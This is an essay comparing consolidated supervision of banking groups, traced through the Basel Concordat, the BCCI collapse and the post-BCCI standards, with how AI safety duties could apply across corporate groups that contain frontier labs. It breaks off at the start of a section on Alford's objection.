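# Consolidated supervision of financial groups as a model for group-wide AI safety obligations

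## What consolidated supervision is and why it is compared with AI safety obligations

Consolidated supervision is a method of bank regulation in which an authority examines a bank and its related financial companies as if they were one business. Regulators adopted it because a large bank is usually a group, meaning a parent company and all the companies it controls, directly or through others. A regulator who examines only the accounts and conduct of each licensed company separately, which is called solo supervision, may find them all in order and still know little about the condition of the group as a whole.

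Some of the firms that train the most capable AI models also belong to larger groups. Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to Alphabet, which also owns a search engine, a cloud business and YouTube. Legislators have begun to place safety duties on AI developers, but usually on a single company rather than its whole group. Bank regulators have spent half a century on the problem of a regulated company inside a larger group, and AI safety obligations are compared with consolidated supervision because some of what those regulators worked out may be useful for AI.

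Their method developed in stages. At the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt disrupted international markets, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up what is now the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The Committee writes international standards for bank regulators and meets at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, one of the Committee's first aims was that no banking establishment should escape supervision. In 1975 it issued the Concordat, a paper on how the authorities of different countries should divide the work. It issued a paper on consolidated supervision in 1979 and a revised Concordat in May 1983. The idea was therefore well established when BCCI, an international bank that no single authority oversaw as a whole, collapsed in 1991. In July 1992 the Committee turned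 parts of the Concordat into minimum standards. In 1997 it published the first Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision, a list of what a sound national system needs. The current version has 29 principles and took effect in April 2024.

### Separate companies, limited liability and licences

A company is a legal person. It owns property, signs contracts and owes money in its own name, separately from its shareholders, even when a shareholder is another company. Large firms make heavy use of this separation. *Corporate Groups* (Sáez and Gutiérrez, 2021) reports a median of 439 subsidiaries (companies that another company controls) for the 50 largest members of the MSCI World Index, a list of big listed firms. It gives two main reasons for creating subsidiaries. A parent may want to put assets beyond the reach of creditors, tax authorities and others with a claim on it, or it may want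 a partner to help run those assets. The paper's ownership data fit these reasons fairly well, since parents mostly own either all of a subsidiary or exactly half.

Limited liability provides much of a parent company's insulation from harm its subsidiaries cause. Suppose a parent puts $50 million into a subsidiary, which then causes $400 million of damage. The victims can take whatever the subsidiary owns, but the parent loses its $50 million and, as a rule, nothing more. The US Supreme Court called this a general principle of corporate law in *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a polluting plant. A parent is liable for its subsidiary's acts only where a court may "pierce the corporate veil", or disregard the separation between the two, for example because the parent used the subsidiary to commit fraud. The parent remains liable for its own acts.

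Limited liability is usually defended as a way to protect small, passive investors from ruin. *Towards a Legal Theory of the Firm*, a paper on how groups respond to liability rules, points out that this defence is much weaker when the investor is itself a company, and that countries differ in how far they shield parent companies. German law, for example, tends to treat a subsidiary as an integral part of the group that controls it. Groups seem to respond to these differences. In *Managing risk in corporate groups*, Belenzon, Lee and Patacconi (2023) argue that where courts rarely hold parents liable for their subsidiaries, a group can contain its risks better by turning more of its units into separate companies. If they are right, the law partly determines where a group draws the boundaries between its companies, and a safety rule that applies only up to one of those boundaries gives the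 group a reason to move it.

The law professor Mariana Pargendler argues in *The New Corporate Law of Corporate Groups* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) that how far the law insulates companies in a group from one another is a choice of public policy. Since 2003, for example, Delaware has let a parent's shareholders inspect a subsidiary's books without first showing fraud or abuse. She also finds that countries that look through company boundaries for such purposes do not always hold parents liable for their subsidiaries. Britain often looks through those boundaries but rarely imposes liability on the parent. Her evidence concerns shareholders' rights, so applying it to safety regulators is an inference, but it is plausible that a legislature could open a subsidiary's records to a supervisor without changing limited liability.

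A licence follows the same boundaries. The state grants it to one legal person on certain conditions. A sister company is a separate legal person that has received no licence and accepted no conditions. A banking licence is valuable. Under *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024), the chapter containing the Basel Committee's tests for national systems, the law should generally allow only licensed banks to take deposits from the public, and should control the use of the word "bank" in names. The supervisor can fine the licence holder, order it to change course or take the licence away, but it has no such power over a sister company that sells furniture.

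Technology companies normally offer payments or loans through licensed subsidiaries, as *Big tech regulation* (Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes. Financial rules then apply to those subsidiaries but not to the rest of the group, although some of the risk comes from customer data and computing systems that several subsidiaries share.

Bank supervisors rely partly on a bank's licence to oversee companies in its group that the licence does not cover. The Basel Committee expects the licensing authority to satisfy itself, before granting a licence, that the structure of the bank and its wider group will not hinder supervision. Afterwards, the supervisor should have the power to review the activities of the parent and its affiliates (companies that control the bank, are controlled by it, or are under common control with it) and to obtain the information it needs, either from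 them or through the bank. If the parent will not produce its documents, the supervisor can press the bank for them, and the bank could lose its licence.

### Solo, consolidated and group-wide views

According to the Basel Committee's *Introduction to the Core Principles* (2024), a supervisor should assess a bank inside a corporate group in several ways. Solo supervision covers the bank alone. Consolidated supervision covers the bank and the other companies in the "banking group" as a unit. Group-wide supervision also covers the effects that companies outside the banking group might have on the bank. Those companies may strengthen the bank, as when a rich parent can put in more money, or weaken it.

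The glossary of the Basel Committee (2024) defines a banking group as the holding company (a company whose main business is owning other companies), the bank and its offices, and their subsidiaries, affiliates and joint ventures at home and abroad. This definition leaves the group's boundary somewhat unclear, since an affiliate could be almost anything under the same parent. The Committee adds that risks from non-financial companies in the wider group may also matter, and that consolidated supervision goes beyond accounting consolidation, which adds subsidiaries' figures into the parent's published accounts.

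Suppose a bank owns a leasing company, and the bank's parent also owns a supermarket chain that trades under the bank's name. The bank has lent $60 million to a builder, and the leasing company has $50 million at stake with the same builder. If the limit for any one customer is $80 million, each company is within it on its own. Together they have $110 million at risk, which a supervisor discovers only by taking the consolidated view. The group-wide view covers the risk that the supermarket chain fails and depositors, alarmed by the shared name, withdraw their money from the bank even though none of its loans has gone bad.

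Much of bank supervision concerns capital. Capital is the owners' money in a bank, equal to its assets minus everything it owes. Losses use up capital before they reach depositors and other creditors.

Supervision is stricter within the banking group than for companies in the wider group. Within the banking group, the supervisor applies standards on a consolidated basis for capital, large exposures and dealings with related parties, among other things. For companies outside it, the Basel Committee asks the supervisor to know their material activities and to act when risks from them, particularly contagion and damage to reputation, may endanger the bank. The Committee also wants the supervisor to keep supervising each bank in the group individually. Limited liability suggests why, since a group can be healthy overall while one bank's depositors are at risk because the money sits in a sister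 company with no obligation to hand it over.

### A safety duty that names one company

A lab here means the company or division that trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Many labs publish a safety framework, which sets out how they will test their most capable models and what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. In September 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act made it compulsory for a "large frontier developer" to write, implement and publish a framework that applies to its own frontier models, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The developer must also send California summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using those models internally.

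California takes the group into account in one respect. The definitions in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* count affiliates' revenues towards the $500 million that makes a developer "large". But the duty falls on the developer, the person that trained the model. New York comes closer to requiring a licence, though its prohibition also applies to the developer. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) provides that no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

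*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives good reasons for regulating a company instead of a single model, some of them drawn from finance. A drug does not usually become riskier because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a lapse in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking. A developer might let a rival state steal an algorithmic secret, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and no test of a model's properties would reveal either. Two models may also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has some.

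In Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, one developer has both models. If two companies in the same group each had one of the models, a supervisor that watched only one company would know about only half of the danger. This is the AI counterpart of the builder who borrowed from both the bank and the leasing company, though applying the example to a group is an inference.

They foresee that a developer might spread its research spending over several companies to keep each below a regulatory threshold. They reply that the law has dealt with such manoeuvres elsewhere, for example through common-control tests in banking regulation, and that an attempt would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. This may well settle who falls under the law, but it leaves open which companies in the group must meet which obligations, and who checks that they do. A group may also have its models in one company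 and its chips in another without any bad faith, for the ordinary reasons that Sáez and Gutiérrez describe.

### The example group

An invented technology group, meaning a group with several technology businesses of which one is a frontier lab, will serve for worked examples.

| Company | What it does | Parent's holding |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Owns the others; trains no model | |
| Lab | Trains frontier models; revenue of $300 million | 100% |
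| Cloud | Rents out computing power; revenue of $20 billion | 100% |
| Platform | Runs a social network | 60% |
| Startup | Independent young company | 30% and a board seat |

Startup is included as a hard case. It belongs to the group only if holding 30% of its shares and a seat on its board amounts to control. Holdings of this size do occur in practice. Ehrentraud and colleagues report that the Chinese technology companies Ant Group and Tencent each had a 30% stake in a bank.

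Suppose now that the law puts a safety duty only on Lab. Lab trains a model, tests it under its safety framework and judges it acceptable, provided that filters block requests for help with weapons. It then supplies a copy to Platform. Platform trains the copy further on its own data so that it can manage users' accounts, removes the filters because they slow it down, and releases the result to the public on Cloud's chips. Lab has followed its framework for its own version. Platform has no framework and has promised no tests, and whether the extra training makes it a developer too depends on the statute's definition. Cloud knows how much computing power the model uses and perhaps little else. Parent could have told Platform to keep the filters, but the duty does not apply to Parent because it has trained nothing.

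A legislator could narrow this gap without treating the group as a unit, by forbidding Lab to hand over a model unless the recipient accepts the same safeguards. But Lab does not control Platform. If Platform breaks the agreement, Lab's remedy is to sue a sister company, and Parent, which controls both, may not want it to.

The question is therefore which parts of bank group supervision carry over to a group like this one, and which depend on features that only banks have. AI proposals have so far borrowed single pieces, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do with common control, so anyone who wants to transfer the whole system has to infer many of the steps. A list of the companies in the group, access to their records and a named authority responsible for the whole do not obviously depend on the group being a bank. It is less clear that capital requirements would carry over. The Basel Committee's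 1988 accord required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, which gave supervisors a common measure for very different businesses. There is no accepted unit for adding the danger of a model at Lab to the danger of one at Platform, and money in reserve would not undo a catastrophe. The state also has less legal power over the company, since California requires it to publish a framework but does not issue a licence that could be withdrawn.

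The purpose also differs. Bank supervisors examine the rest of the group mainly for risks it poses to the bank. An AI supervisor would be at least as concerned that the rest of the group might use the lab's model to harm outsiders. So size and financial ties are a poor guide to which companies matter. A tiny affiliate that has never lent the lab money would deserve close attention if it held a copy of the model.

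## How BCCI escaped supervision under the Basel Concordat

### From Herstatt to the 1983 Concordat

Herstatt, a small bank with mainly domestic business, failed in 1974, which led to the creation of the Basel Committee. Franklin National, once the twentieth-largest bank in the United States, failed that October. It was the largest bank failure in the country's history at the time. Laifer (1992) recounts in *Putting the Super Back in the Supervision of International Banking, Post-BCCI* that regulators concluded that their national banking systems were connected and that they urgently needed to cooperate.

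The first Concordat was the Basle Committee's 1975 *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (Basle is an older spelling of Basel). According to Laifer, its central principle was that two authorities should share responsibility for a bank's foreign offices: the home authority, where the bank or its parent is based, and the host authority, where the office operates. The Concordat had no legal force, and when two authorities share responsibility, each may expect the other to act.

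When the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano collapsed in 1982, the Bank of Italy took responsibility for rescuing the group's Italian operations but refused responsibility for its operations abroad, especially those in Luxembourg and South America. Luxembourg also refused responsibility for the group's subsidiary there.

The revised Concordat, the Basle Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), dealt only with supervision, not with who should rescue a failing bank. It kept the Committee's original aim that no foreign banking establishment should escape supervision and added a second principle, that the supervision should be adequate. Home and host authorities were to check on each other. If the host's supervision was inadequate, the home authority should extend its own supervision to the foreign office or discourage the bank from keeping that office.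 If a host authority thought that supervision of the parent was inadequate or non-existent, it should discourage the local office from operating or, if it had the power, prohibit it from doing so. Alternatively, it could let the office operate under special conditions.

The Concordat divided supervision according to legal form. A branch is legally part of the bank that opens it, so the home authority was mainly responsible for judging its solvency (whether its assets cover its debts). For a subsidiary, the home and host authorities shared that responsibility. The Concordat also included consolidated supervision, under which parent banks and their authorities monitor a group's risks and capital adequacy across all its business worldwide. The Committee specifically mentioned concentrations of risk, and warned that bank secrecy laws in some countries might keep the home authority from getting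 the information it needed.

This definition assumes that there is a parent bank. The Committee's instructions were much weaker for groups headed by a holding company. If a bank headed the group and had a holding company below it, the bank's home authority "should make sure" that the holding company and its subsidiaries were adequately supervised, or else not allow the arrangement. If a holding company headed the group and had banks in several countries below it, the authorities responsible for those banks "should endeavour to coordinate" their supervision. The Committee did not say which authority should lead or what to do if coordination failed.

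Laifer reads this passage as making an exception to the consolidation principle, so that no home authority had to supervise such a group as a whole. The wording is less definite. The Committee did not exempt these groups from its rule that no establishment should escape supervision, and a host authority could still refuse entry to their banks. Herring, by contrast, reads the Concordat in *BCCI & Barings* as making Luxembourg responsible for consolidated supervision of BCCI. But Laifer seems right about the practical effect, because an authority could decline to lead the supervision of such a group without breaking any clear rule, and the rules were in any case only recommendations.

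### A bank with two homes and a third headquarters

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) was a group of this kind. Its founder, the Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi, started BCCI SA, a bank in Luxembourg, in September 1972. The bank opened a London office two months later. In December 1974 the group acquired a Luxembourg holding company, BCCI Holdings, which became the bank's parent. A second bank, BCCI Overseas, followed in the Cayman Islands in November 1975. These dates come from *Three Rivers District Council v. Bank of England* (2001), a House of Lords judgment in a lawsuit over the collapse. The structure was already eight years old when the 1983 text appeared, so Abedi did not design it around that text.

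A Treasury minister described the group's eventual extent in a Commons debate of 6 November, recorded in Hansard (1992).

| Company | Place of incorporation | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| BCCI Holdings | Luxembourg | Owned the companies below |
| BCCI SA | Luxembourg | 47 branches in 13 countries, including Britain |
| BCCI Overseas | Cayman Islands | 63 branches in 28 countries |
| Other subsidiaries and affiliates | Various | 255 banking offices in 28 countries |

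The group did little business in either place where its two banks were incorporated. Abedi and his senior managers ran it from London. Each bank had its own auditor, and neither auditor had the right to examine the whole group. This lasted until the late 1980s. Herring reports that the accounting firm Price Waterhouse then refused to sign the accounts unless it could audit the entire group.

*The BCCI Affair*, a report to the US Senate by Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown, concludes that Abedi devised this structure specifically to evade government control. Its chapter on supervision, *The Regulators*, includes testimony from John Heimann, a former US Comptroller of the Currency, on how such arrangements work. He said that some Americans had owned both state-chartered and nationally chartered banks, which had different examiners, and had moved assets between them to get better examination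 results. An owner could move a bad loan out of one bank before its examiners arrived and return it after they left. Heimann said the practice stopped when the agencies began to coordinate their examinations.

Heimann had already encountered BCCI in the 1970s as New York's chief bank regulator, when a young man of modest means applied to buy a New York bank with BCCI's backing. Heimann found that BCCI had two auditors, no central regulator and no consolidated financial report. He concluded that nobody could determine its true condition, and he stopped the application without needing to find any fraud.

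### Whose job was it?

Luxembourg was the closest thing BCCI had to a home authority, but it did not want that role. Its supervisor, the Institut Monétaire Luxembourgeois, later told a parliamentary committee in London that 98% of the group's activities fell outside its jurisdiction. It had no right even to obtain BCCI's records in Britain. As Herring points out, Luxembourg also had little financial incentive to supervise the group, because it offered BCCI no deposit insurance or emergency lending. The Cayman Islands did even less to supervise BCCI. Kerry and Brown write that the islands did not regulate the banks they licensed, and that banks went there for that reason.

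The Bank of England, which supervised banks in Britain, regarded BCCI as a foreign bank and therefore as Luxembourg's responsibility. Under the Banking Act 1979, the Bank could rely on a foreign supervisor's assurance that an institution's managers were suitable and its business prudent, provided the institution's principal place of business was abroad. In June 1980 the Bank refused to recognise BCCI SA as a full bank but licensed it to take deposits. It relied on Luxembourg under this provision even though, as the House of Lords noted, BCCI SA's principal place of business was by then in the United Kingdom.

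In 1985 Luxembourg suggested that BCCI put its British business into a separate British company, so that the Bank of England could become the lead regulator. The Bank discouraged the idea. One of its directors, Brian Quinn, later explained: "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate."

That December its examiners spent a week at BCCI's treasury in London. One of them wrote in a memorandum that BCCI's real head office occupied six floors of a building in Leadenhall Street and that the Bank of England was in effect its main supervisor. He proposed offering BCCI a better legal status in Britain if it moved its central staff out of the building. Kerry and Brown infer from the memorandum that the Bank had only just discovered where BCCI's headquarters were. This is doubtful, because the House of Lords describes officials earlier in the decade complaining that reliance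 on Luxembourg was unsatisfactory and considering whether the Bank should supervise the whole group.

In the United States, individual states licensed BCCI's offices, which could not take deposits from Americans. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, believed it had no jurisdiction over them. Thus no authority on either side of the Atlantic regarded supervising the whole of BCCI as mainly its own responsibility.

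### The banks BCCI owned in secret

BCCI's American business was much larger than those offices. In 1981 the Federal Reserve allowed a group of Middle Eastern investors to buy Financial General Bankshares, a Washington bank holding company, through a company called CCAH. The investors and their lawyers had falsely assured the Federal Reserve that BCCI was neither financing nor directing the purchase. The investors were nominees who held the shares in their own names on BCCI's behalf. The bank, later renamed First American, became the largest of four American banks that BCCI secretly acquired.

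By early 1985 the Central Intelligence Agency knew about BCCI's purchase of First American and had told the Treasury and the Comptroller's office. It had not told the Federal Reserve, which was responsible for First American. Tax investigators briefed a Federal Reserve official in February 1989. A week later the Federal Reserve concluded that there was no evidence of irregular contacts between First American and BCCI, and soon afterwards it let First American buy another bank.

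In December 1989 a Bank of England official mentioned informally that some of First American's shareholders had loans from BCCI. When the Federal Reserve asked for details the following spring, the Bank replied that it was having difficulty obtaining the information. By then, according to *The Regulators*, the Bank knew that BCCI had lent $850 million against CCAH's shares. The Federal Reserve did not open a formal investigation until January 1991, after the Manhattan district attorney, Robert Morgenthau, told it about an auditors' report describing the loans. Kerry and Brown estimate that the Bank of England's silence delayed the investigation by about eight months.

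Consolidated accounts would not have listed First American among BCCI's subsidiaries, because BCCI used nominees to hide its ownership. But the accounts might have shown the loans to those nominees. When a bank lends hundreds of millions of dollars to a few people against the shares of one American company, a supervisor should ask about the concentration of risk, regardless of who owns the company.

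### The college, the rescue and the closure

Luxembourg could not find another lead regulator, so it pressed for a supervisory college, a standing meeting of the authorities that supervise different parts of one group. Luxembourg considered this second best to consolidated supervision. The college was formed in 1987 and first met in April 1988. It eventually included authorities from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain, Switzerland, France, Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands, and the Federal Reserve occasionally attended as an observer.

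The best account of the first meeting is in the 1992 report by Lord Justice Bingham, an English appeal judge whom the British government appointed to examine its own authorities' supervision of BCCI. In a passage that *The Regulators* quotes, he says the supervisors discussed BCCI's very large loans, including those to CCAH's shareholders, but did not examine them in detail or ask when BCCI would reduce them. When they considered inviting more countries, Abedi's deputy, Swaleh Naqvi, objected that the college would become unmanageable and said he wanted one supervisor for the whole group. Kerry and Brown think his real concern was to keep the Americans out.

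In the spring of 1989, Price Waterhouse told the college that some of the largest borrowers were not even paying interest. Neither Luxembourg nor the Bank of England asked for any specific action, and Price Waterhouse approved the accounts again.

On 18 April 1990 BCCI's auditors, Price Waterhouse, warned the Bank of England again, reporting that some transactions had been "false and deceitful" and that they could not tell how far the fraud went. The government and ruling family of Abu Dhabi, who had large deposits in BCCI, agreed to put in $1.2 billion and guarantee its losses. Price Waterhouse then signed the 1989 accounts. With the Bank's agreement, BCCI moved its headquarters, officers and records to Abu Dhabi, where American and British investigators later had great trouble reaching them. Depositors knew nothing of this. Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the Bank's governor, later told a committee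 of MPs that the evidence at the time pointed to individual frauds, not a fraudulent bank. He said that if the Bank closed a bank for every such act, "we would have rather fewer banks than we do at the moment".

In June 1990 Luxembourg acknowledged that it could no longer supervise the group effectively and gave BCCI 12 to 15 months to leave. The authorities and the owners then worked on a plan to replace BCCI's dozens of companies with three banks, based in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong. An advantage of the plan was that each bank would have had its business and its supervisor in the same place. But the same shareholders would have owned all three, and according to Herring none of the prospective host countries was willing to supervise the group as a whole. Kerry made this objection in a letter to the chairman of the Federal Reserve in April 1991.

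In March 1991 the Bank of England ordered a formal investigation of BCCI, and on 22 June Price Waterhouse delivered a draft report that described falsified records, 70 companies created to disguise lending to a single customer, and outsiders who had told the auditors that fictitious loans were real. On 5 July the Bank of England asked a court to appoint a provisional liquidator, and authorities in Luxembourg, the Cayman Islands, the United States and elsewhere closed BCCI's offices in their own countries.

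Kerry and Brown give much of the credit for BCCI's closure to Morgenthau, who was about to indict the bank, which would have caused a run on it anyway. The British government credited the Bank of England, which acted within two weeks of the draft report. Both accounts can be true, but only Morgenthau's investigation was independent of the authorities that had been trying to save the bank.

### What depositors lost

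*The Regulators* puts the number of BCCI's depositors at about one million. According to figures given to the Commons, BCCI had 25 branches in Britain, with more than 53,000 sterling accounts and £1.85 billion of deposits. Only £240 million of those deposits, or 13%, belonged to UK residents, which may have made it easier for a national authority to think of BCCI as foreign.

Laifer, using press reports, lists four main frauds:

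- BCCI concealed $633 million of trading losses.
- It spent $346 million on its illegal purchases of American banks.
- It spent $725 million on manipulating accounts to support its largest borrower.
- It allegedly spent over $500 million on secretly acquiring control of 56% of its own shares.

Covering all this up cost about $2 billion more. The liquidators at first projected a loss of $10 billion and expected creditors to recover at most ten cents on the dollar. Herring reports that creditors received their first payment only in December 1996 but had recovered 75% of their claims by June 2003, partly because of money that American prosecutors had seized.

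### Would consolidated supervision have stopped it?

There are two explanations for why BCCI lasted so long. One is that its structure gave each authority only a partial view of the group. The other is that BCCI lied to the authorities and they were reluctant to act on what they found out. Both could be true, but they call for different remedies. Making one authority responsible for the whole group would solve much of the problem if structure was the main cause, but a single authority might have been just as reluctant to act.

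The audit history is some evidence for the structural explanation. BCCI's accounts seem to have been false from the beginning, and two separate auditors failed to expose this for about fifteen years. Once one firm audited the whole group, it found the fraud in only a few years. A supervisor who could see the whole group in 1980 would probably have found at least the concentrated lending much sooner.

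The authorities' conduct from 1988 onwards is harder to explain in this way. The college knew about the large loans at its first meeting and did nothing effective about them. The Bank of England had evidence of fraud in April 1990, but BCCI stayed open for almost fifteen more months. An authority could also refuse a group a licence without seeing the whole of it, as Heimann had shown in New York. In a passage read out in the Commons debate, Bingham said that the Bank of England was "not only entitled but obliged" to refuse a licence under the 1979 Act if a group's structure prevented the Bank from finding out how the group did business. He also thought strong action to change BCCI's structure might have prevented some of the fraud or exposed it much earlier, though he would not speculate about how different events would have been.

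The Bank's defenders had some good arguments. The minister who opened the debate said that in 1979 BCCI was profitable, its auditors had not qualified their reports and Luxembourg was not complaining. The Bank's legal duty was to protect depositors, and closing a bank can hurt them. Over about six years the Bank had persuaded troubled banks to take remedial action on 35 occasions without loss to depositors, and had revoked 17 authorisations. John Major, then prime minister, went further in *Mr Major's Comments on BCCI* (John Major Archive, 1993), blaming a monstrous criminal fraud rather than poor regulation. The fraud explains much of what the Bank failed to see, but not why it relied on Luxembourg to supervise a group run openly from London.

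Neither inquiry was ideally placed to judge the Bank of England. The minister complained that Kerry had not sought British evidence or let people question his conclusions. Bingham worked in private, without lawyers for the depositors to put the case against the Bank, and the government withheld his appendices. Kerry and Brown write that the Bank inadvertently became party to a cover-up in 1990, whereas Bingham, according to the government's statement of 22 October in Hansard (1992), found no cover-up and no bad faith. He did find the Bank's supervision deficient in certain respects and thought it had relied on Luxembourg for too long.

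The courts settled part of this disagreement. In 2001 the House of Lords held that judges could not rely on Bingham's findings to dismiss the depositors' claims, and let the case go to trial. The liquidators dropped the case in November 2005, and the Bank of England (2006) reported that the judge completely exonerated the Bank and its staff. But the claim was for misfeasance in public office, which requires bad faith, not just incompetence, so the Bank's victory does not contradict Bingham's criticism of how well it supervised BCCI.

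Consolidated supervision alone would probably have shortened BCCI's life without preventing the fraud. The supervisor would still have been combining false accounts, and would have missed any bank held through nominees if it relied on a list of subsidiaries. To catch BCCI early, it would also have had to check the records independently and be willing to close a bank that still looked solvent.

Still, the supervisory structure caused some of the reluctance. The Bank of England could spend years trying to pass responsibility for BCCI to others because the rules did not clearly assign it to the Bank. An authority with clear responsibility for the whole group might have been just as slow to close it, but it could not have answered a warning by saying that Luxembourg was responsible.

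### A parent that nobody regulates

The 1983 Concordat made the supervisor of a group's parent bank responsible for the whole group. BCCI's parent was a holding company, not a bank, so no supervisor was clearly responsible for the group. An honest group with the same structure would have had the same gap in its supervision.

The example group has this structure, with Parent at the top. If a law made Lab's supervisor responsible for Lab and its subsidiaries, that supervisor would have no authority over Cloud or Platform, which are connected to Lab only through Parent. Other agencies might regulate Cloud's data centres or Platform's treatment of its users. Without a further rule, Lab's supervisor and these agencies, like BCCI's supervisors, could coordinate but would not have to. This is an inference from banking, but it depends only on the group's structure, not on what its companies sell.

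Assigning responsibility to the country where Parent is incorporated would not be enough. Luxembourg had the closest formal claim to supervise BCCI, but the managers and most of the important records were in London. Suppose Parent were registered in a small country with no AI supervisor, while its executives worked in California and decided there which companies received Lab's models. The authority formally responsible for the group would then know little about the decisions that mattered. Regulators in the country where Lab trains its models would know more, but they might reasonably say, as the Bank of England did, that they were not responsible for regulating the group.

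Bingham thought the most important lesson of the affair was that governments should outlaw group structures that deny supervisors a clear view of how a bank does business. Under such a rule, the group must arrange itself so that somebody can supervise it, or lose its licence. The rules that followed BCCI, including the Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992), similarly made effective supervision at home a condition of banking abroad. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule only if it had some permission to withhold. The Bank of England could have refused BCCI a licence in 1980 but granted it anyway, whereas California does not license AI developers and so has no licence to refuse.

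## Who supervises the whole group: home and host authorities

The Basle Committee kept the Concordat after BCCI. Its members still thought the principles sound, but admitted that supervisors had to make a greater effort to apply them. In July 1992 the Basle Committee therefore rewrote some of the principles as four minimum standards, which the authorities of the Group of Ten would "expect each other to observe":

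1. A home authority that is capable of consolidated supervision should supervise every international bank and banking group.
2. A bank should open an office abroad only with the consent of both its home authority and the host.
3. Home authorities should have the right to gather information from their banks' foreign offices.
4. A host that finds any of this missing may restrict the bank's operations or keep it out.

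The Concordat had already advised host authorities in 1983 to keep out banks whose parents nobody supervised properly. The new standards gave hosts a procedure for deciding whether a bank's parent was properly supervised, and set a consequence for admitting the bank if it was not.

### How a host decides

Suppose a bank licensed in Austria belongs to a group based in Canada and wants to open a branch in Singapore. Singapore's supervisor is the host authority. The Austrian and Canadian supervisors are both home authorities, because the Austrian one is responsible for the bank and the Canadian one for the whole group.

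Singapore first checks whether it has an understanding with the home authorities that each side may gather information from its own banks' offices in the other's territory. It then checks whether the home authorities have consented to the new branch. In practice it asks Austria, which has to make sure that Canada agrees. Finally, it judges whether the home authorities can carry out consolidated supervision.

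The hard part for the host is judging whether the home authority is capable. A capable home authority receives figures on the group's worldwide business and checks, by inspection or other means, that they are reliable. It can stop the group from adopting a structure that hinders supervision, and from opening offices in particular countries. The host is supposed to consider the home authority's legal powers, its working practices and the host's own past dealings with it. Luxembourg would have failed this test as the home authority for BCCI.

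If the home authority falls short and is not working to improve, the host should refuse the bank. It may instead admit the bank under restrictions, but it must then supervise the local offices itself on a "stand-alone" basis, as though they were a separate group. The Bank of England had taken neither course with BCCI.

The Committee also tried to stop authorities from passing responsibility for a bank back and forth. Before an office opens, the home and host authorities should each consider whether the Concordat's usual division of work suits the case, given what the office will do and where the group's managers are based. An authority that thinks it does not must start talks, and the two must then agree explicitly on which of them leads. An authority that says nothing is treated as accepting the usual division. Responsibility for a bank could still fall to an authority badly placed to supervise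 it, but it would be clear which authority was responsible.

The other standards have little force without the host's right to refuse entry. No international body could compel a home authority to be diligent, but a host can refuse a bank without anyone's help, and it has a reason to do so when its own residents' deposits are at risk. Refusal also puts pressure on the country responsible for the weak supervision, because its banks lose foreign business and will probably press their government for a better supervisor. But hosts like foreign business too. A financial centre that competes for banks may be slow to turn one away, and the Committee could not force it to.

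### The standards become law

The US Congress passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act in December 1991, seven months before the Committee's standards appeared. *Foreign Banks* (1996), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, reports that before the Act a foreign bank could open a branch with a licence from a single state. Federal authorities had no say over the bank's entry and could not close the branch.

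The 1991 act amended the U.S. Congress' *International Banking Act of 1978* (1978) to require the Federal Reserve's approval for every new office of a foreign bank. Before approving a branch, the Federal Reserve must normally find that the bank is subject to "comprehensive supervision or regulation on a consolidated basis" in its home country. The bank must also have supplied the information needed to assess its application. As the statute stood in 2010, the Federal Reserve could make an exception if the home authorities were "actively working" towards consolidated supervision. It could also close an existing state-licensed branch if the home country had no such supervision and was making no demonstrable progress towards it. The statute is less strict than the Basle standards about the home authority's consent, which the Federal Reserve may take into account but does not have to require.

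By 29 January 1996 foreign banks had filed 96 applications under the act. The Federal Reserve had approved 45, was still considering 28 and had returned six, mostly for lack of information. Applicants had withdrawn the other 17. The test was probably more than a formality, even though the Federal Reserve had not formally refused any application. GAO lists supervision among the reasons for withdrawals, and the Federal Reserve encouraged banks to meet its staff before applying, which gave weak candidates a chance to give up quietly. Reviews took more than a year on average, partly because some applicants did not understand how much detail they had to provide about their home supervision. But 18 of the approvals were for representative offices, which cannot take deposits or make loans, and for these the Federal Reserve did not always insist on consolidated supervision.

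The European Union followed in June 1995 with a directive, a law that member states must write into their own legislation. Its preamble mentions only "certain events", but the glossary of the FCA, the British financial regulator, links it to BCCI by listing it as the *Post-BCCI Directive*. The directive required authorities to refuse a licence if a firm's close links with other companies or people, or the law of a non-EU country governing one of those companies, would prevent effective supervision (European Parliament and Council, 1995). A bank had to have its head office in the same member state as its registered office, a rule that BCCI SA would have broken. Auditors now had to tell supervisors promptly about serious problems. Member states had until July 1996 to comply, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 1995/26*, and later directives replaced this one in stages.

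The American and European laws set different tests. The Federal Reserve considers whether a foreign authority supervises the group properly, while a European authority applying the 1995 directive considers whether the group's structure allows the European authority to do its own job. The European test can be applied even when the foreign country has no supervisor, which matters for AI.

### Alford's objection and what followed

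In *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), the legal scholar Duncan Alford argued that the standards did not significantly improve international bank regulation, would be difficult to implement, and had gaps through which banks could still avoid supervision.

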